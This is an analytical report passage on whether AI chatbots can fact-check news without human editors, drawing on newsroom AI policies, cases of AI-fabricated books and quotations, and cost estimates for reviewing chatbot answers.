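Looking up a published fact-check is probably the best candidate for working without an editor, because the chatbot only has to pass on a verdict that people have already reached. It still needs testing. Cal Poly DxHub gives no error rate, and the models in the PolitiFact study often gave a verdict when the matching article was missing. Claims that resemble an old hoax are a particular risk. If someone asked about a genuine new photograph of a shark on a flooded road, the nearest article might be about a fake one. Snopes could measure such errors by having an editor check a random sample of answers each week.

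### Evidence, drafting and the verdict

Full Fact is much more cautious about the later steps. Its *How we use AI in our editorial work* allows staff to use AI for research but requires them to fully verify the results. A person writes every fact-check, and at least two senior colleagues review it.

Some evidence becomes available only when a reporter asks for it. In August 2026, Snopes (2026) described its check of a claim that AI companies were destroying books, including rare ones, after scanning them to train their models. Court documents supported a rating of "mostly true" for Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that the company had told *The Guardian* it did not scan "rare or antiquarian" books. Snopes asked Anthropic what "rare" meant. The spokesperson first repeated the statement, but under further questioning explained that the company distinguished collectible books from ones that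 were merely hard to find. Snopes kept its rating. A chatbot with web search could have found the company's denial, but not the explanation of what it meant, which was not yet public.

News organisations allow AI a larger role in preparing material. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, says it told staff in 2023 to treat AI output as "unvetted source material". According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), the July 2026 version permits AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries and headlines. AI may not replace source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review all output.

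Other rules differ mainly on the use of AI in writing. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, quotes several of them. The *Financial Times* bans generative AI from writing article text unless an exception is approved. *The Wall Street Journal* allows more uses but requires a journalist to review work that includes AI material. NewsGuard uses AI for copy-editing and translation, but not to judge websites.

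| Step | What software does | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitors, labels and ranks them at Full Fact | A fact-checker chooses what to investigate |
| Matching to earlier checks | Sends alerts at Full Fact; searches the archive for FactBot | A fact-checker at Full Fact; nobody for each FactBot answer |
| Gathering evidence | Transcribes, translates, summarises and searches for images | The reporter verifies the results |
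| Drafting | Writes FactBot's answers; suggests headlines and summaries at AP | A journalist at AP; nobody for each FactBot answer |
| Giving the verdict | Repeats published Snopes verdicts in FactBot | Fact-checkers and editors decide all new verdicts |
| Approving publication | Nothing, except that FactBot answers automatically | Two senior colleagues at Full Fact; at least one editor for a Snopes article; a journalist at AP |

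"A journalist reviews it" can mean opening every source or reading once for spelling mistakes. CNTI's research review *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* found that newsroom policies tend to state principles and values but give little practical guidance. The Society of Professional Journalists is revising its American ethics code, largely because of AI, but Noveck (2026) notes in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that nobody can enforce the code.

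### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page summer guide recommending books that did not exist, including *Tidewater*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly by Andy Weir. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list with AI. *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reproduces his admission that he usually checked such material but had not this time. Another article in the guide quoted a paper on hammocks by a University of Colorado professor, but the technology site 404 Media could not find the paper.

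The Chicago Sun-Times had bought its AI-generated summer guide from King Features, a syndication company owned by the publisher Hearst. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that nobody at the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, had reviewed it. Victor Lim, a vice president there, said the company had never reviewed King Features inserts, because it assumed a newspaper publisher would have its own editorial process. King Features had a strict policy against creating content with AI, but it was unclear who there was responsible for editing the guide, according to Fortune (2025).

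The writer, the syndicator and the newspaper all failed to check the guide, and any of them could have caught the invented novels by looking up the titles in a library catalogue or on a bookseller's website. The ban on AI did not help, because it depended on the freelancer obeying it. Even a careful editor at the *Sun-Times* could not have caught the error, because the guide never reached the newsroom. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) notes that the episode followed a 20 percent cut to the paper's editorial staff. The cut may have mattered less than it seems, because the paper had not reviewed these inserts before then either.

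The *Sun-Times* promised to hold licensed material to the same standards as its own and to label it clearly. This addresses a common gap, because CNTI found that newsroom policies rarely cover buying outside tools. Policies can also overlook syndicated content, and requiring an editor's approval does little if some pages are published without it.

### A politician's invented quotation

In spring 2026, a *New York Times* reporter used an AI tool that turned a summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, into a direct quotation. Tobitt reports that the paper corrected the quotation on May 1, more than two weeks after publication. In a note, the editors said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

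The invented quotation misstated Poilievre's proposal as well as his words. In it, he called members of Parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and told them to resign and stand again. In the speech that the corrected article quotes, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove them. An editor could easily have found the invented version plausible, since it sounded like something an opposition leader would say. The missing step was to check the quotation against a transcript or recording of the speech.

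The technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter in March 2026 over a similar error. The reporter, who was unwell at the time, had tried to extract quotations from a blog post with an AI tool. When it refused, he pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases in his notes and published them as quotations without checking them against the post. The site already had a written AI policy, but a newer, more specific rule bars staff from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source. Following the rule takes some time, but an editor can enforce it by asking where each quotation came from.

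The Danish newspaper *Politiken* had two safeguards for its AI-written fact boxes, an in-house tool based on its own archive and a rule that a person must approve the result. In May 2025, someone used an open AI tool instead and nobody checked the output, so the newspaper published false information about an author's books and prizes.

### Reviewing 200 answers

Full review takes so long that newsrooms will be tempted to check only the answers the chatbot is unsure about. Suppose, for illustration, that an editor puts 200 claims to a chatbot without knowing that all are fabricated. At the rates Wack and colleagues found for false stories, the chatbot rejects 162 (81 percent), leaves 32 unclear (16 percent) and affirms 6 (3 percent). Suppose also that each review takes 20 minutes and, optimistically, catches every error.

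| Answers the editor reviews | Number | Affirmed fabrications found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unclear ones | 32 | 0 of 6 | 11 hours |
| The unclear ones and a random fifth of the rest | 66 | about 1 of 6 | 22 hours |
| All of them | 200 | 6 of 6 | 67 hours |

An editor who reviews only the unclear answers misses all six fabrications that the chatbot affirmed. To be sure of finding them all, the editor would also have to check the 168 confident answers. An editor who checked a random fifth of those would have about a one-in-four chance of missing all six. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular mistake, though it is a good way to estimate an error rate over many weeks.

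In this batch, the editor could find the six fabrications by checking only the claims the chatbot rated true. A real batch would also contain true claims. If there were 200 of them and the chatbot rated 150 true, the six fabrications would be among 156 claims rated true. Checking them all would take 52 hours and still miss any true claim the chatbot had wrongly rejected.

Asking a second chatbot is much cheaper. The number of fabrications that both affirm is

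6 × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the second chatbot affirms a fabrication that the first has affirmed. If their errors were independent and the second also affirmed 3 percent of fabrications, *q* would be 0.03 and only about 0.2 would remain. If both relied on the same false web page, *q* could be close to 1 and nearly all six would remain.

Full Fact's trial gives a rough idea of how correlated the errors are. Before Full Fact published its checks, ChatGPT made major errors on nine claims, and each of the three Gemini models was also wrong on three or four of them. A *q* of three or four in nine would leave two or three of the six fabrications, over ten times as many as if the errors were independent. The estimate rests on only nine claims, and the two systems sometimes gave different wrong answers, which would at least alert an editor.

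Whether full review is worth the time depends on the harm a published error would do. Review pays for itself if

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an answer contains an error, *m* is the share of errors the editor misses, *L* is the cost of publishing an error and *c* is the cost of one review. Among the confident answers above, *p* is 6/168. If the editor now misses half the errors, as automation bias might cause, a 20-minute review is worthwhile when a published error would cost more than about 19 hours of work. A wrong answer about a celebrity's house might not cost that much. A false accusation of a crime almost certainly would.

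### The case for removing editors

The most obvious argument for verifying news without an editor is speed. Grok typically answered questions on X in about a minute, while Community Notes took hours to appear. By the time an editor has approved a correction, many people may have seen and shared the false story. But reliable evidence is scarcest in the first hours, so a fast answer is more likely to be wrong. A newsroom could automate a quick reply that it has not yet verified the story, which would avoid taking a position on whether the story is true.

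Editors also can't handle the volume. Full Fact identified around 300 pledges it could track in the Labour Party's manifesto, according to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, and following them all by hand would take enormous resources. That is a good argument for automated monitoring but a weaker one for automated verdicts, because only a few pledges are likely to change status on any given day and a person can approve those changes. The case for automated verdicts is stronger for readers' questions, because thousands can arrive at once and editors will never get to most of them.

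Lost funding makes this more pressing. Nyariki reports that Google had ended its support for Full Fact, which had received more than £1 million from the company and related funds the previous year. If no editor is available, the realistic choice may be between an unreviewed answer and no answer. For a claim that fact-checkers have already covered, an automatic answer that links to their article is probably better than nothing.

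Chatbots also work in languages that a newsroom's editors can't read. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, in three languages, and 25 organisations in the Arabic-speaking world reported that monitoring became faster and simpler. But NewsGuard found more false answers in Mandarin than in English, and an editor who can't read Mandarin can't tell when a chatbot has misread a Mandarin source. Software can find foreign-language claims, but a newsroom still needs someone who speaks the language to check them before it publishes a verdict.

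Human error is a more serious problem for human verification. In late 2022 and early 2023, the technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers drafted by an AI system. Editors outlined and edited the stories, yet CNET later corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent. Many of the errors were minor, such as incomplete company names, but a review process that leaves so many is of little value. Several people can also make the same mistake, as chatbots do. In May 2026, at least seven British and American news outlets, including *The Telegraph* and the *New York Post*, accepted as real an AI-altered picture of Thai police officers in drag. The picture came from a police station's own Facebook page, so it seemed to have an official source.

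These failures don't show that editors add nothing, because Tobitt's list consists mostly of errors that reached the public, and an error that an editor removes usually leaves no trace. In one of a few recorded successes, editors at *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, challenged several freelancers about their sources in 2025 and received fake phone numbers and broken links. They delayed the issue and identified seven commissioned articles that they strongly suspected were AI-written. They caught these by questioning the writers, which goes beyond checking whether the text reads well.

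Rising accuracy also weakens the case for checking everything. In the example above, an editor reads 28 confident answers for each fabrication the chatbot affirms. If the chatbot made a tenth as many such errors, the editor would read about 280, and staying alert would be much harder. For routine questions with settled answers, the editor's time would be better spent on new stories. But a low error rate on old claims doesn't establish a low rate on new ones.

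### The case for keeping them

The strongest reason to keep editors is that newsrooms often need a verdict before anyone has published reliable evidence. Full Fact's AI team argued that no model could reliably judge whether a claim was true, because this takes real-world knowledge and reasoning. That now looks too sweeping for claims with good published evidence, where models can do very well, but it is still a sound reason for caution about new claims. An editor may not know the answer either, but can wait, send a reporter or publish only what the newsroom has confirmed.

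Developers can also design a chatbot to withhold an answer when its evidence is inadequate. FactBot does this in principle, and better abstention would reduce confident errors. But the system has to detect that the evidence is inadequate, and it can mistake a false page for adequate evidence.

An accurate citation can still support an outdated claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU's audit, describes a Copilot answer that put NATO's membership at 30 countries and accurately cited a 2023 CBC article. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. An editor who opened the link but overlooked the article's date would have found the figure there and might have approved it.

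Contacting people is harder to automate than searching. An AI agent can email a press office, and that may be enough for a simple factual question. But the Snopes reporter had to notice that the company's first reply avoided the question, and then keep asking. In another case, Full Fact's software flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, but the correction depended on one person persuading another. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and approached a newspaper, which then corrected its coverage.

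A publisher can be responsible for a chatbot's answers without having an editor read every one. Newspapers print weather forecasts and share prices without checking each number, and their publishers are still responsible for them. A publisher could treat a well-tested chatbot the same way. But the *Sun-Times* trusted an established supplier in much the same way for its summer guide, and the paper took much of the blame. Its chief executive, Melissa Bell, wrote that it had become "the poster child" for what could go wrong with AI, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

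Verification without an editor is more defensible when errors are rare, minor and easy to correct. A false statement that a named person committed fraud is neither minor nor easy to correct, and a publisher facing a libel claim is unlikely to escape it by blaming a chatbot. AP's rules make its journalists accountable for accuracy whatever tools they use. Anyone with that responsibility needs enough time to examine the evidence, or their approval is only a formality. That time may be getting harder to find. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on 2026 interviews with 20 media managers, describes human oversight as "increasingly under pressure".

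### Testing editors and chatbots on the same new claims

None of the main comparisons since 2023 gave editors and chatbots the same new claims with the same deadline and access to evidence. PolitiFact's trial used claims it had already checked. Full Fact's trial used new ones, but its own reporters supplied the correct answers and did not have the chatbot's time limit. Renault and colleagues compared Grok with hired fact-checkers on the same posts but measured only agreement between the two.

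A fair test would take claims as they reached several newsrooms and give each one to an editor alone, a chatbot alone and an editor with a chatbot. All three would have an hour. The editors could use the phone, because that is part of their job, and the chatbot could use any tools its public version offers. Weeks later, when more evidence was available, an independent panel would judge the answers without knowing which of the three had produced them.

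The panel should score quotations, sources and decisions to abstain as well as verdicts. If each group checked different claims, detecting a difference between 80 and 90 percent accuracy would take about 200 claims per group. Giving all three groups the same claims would probably reduce that number, provided the editors worked separately. The test should include true stories. It should also record how long each answer took, since a newsroom might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy on minor claims if it could check many more of them.
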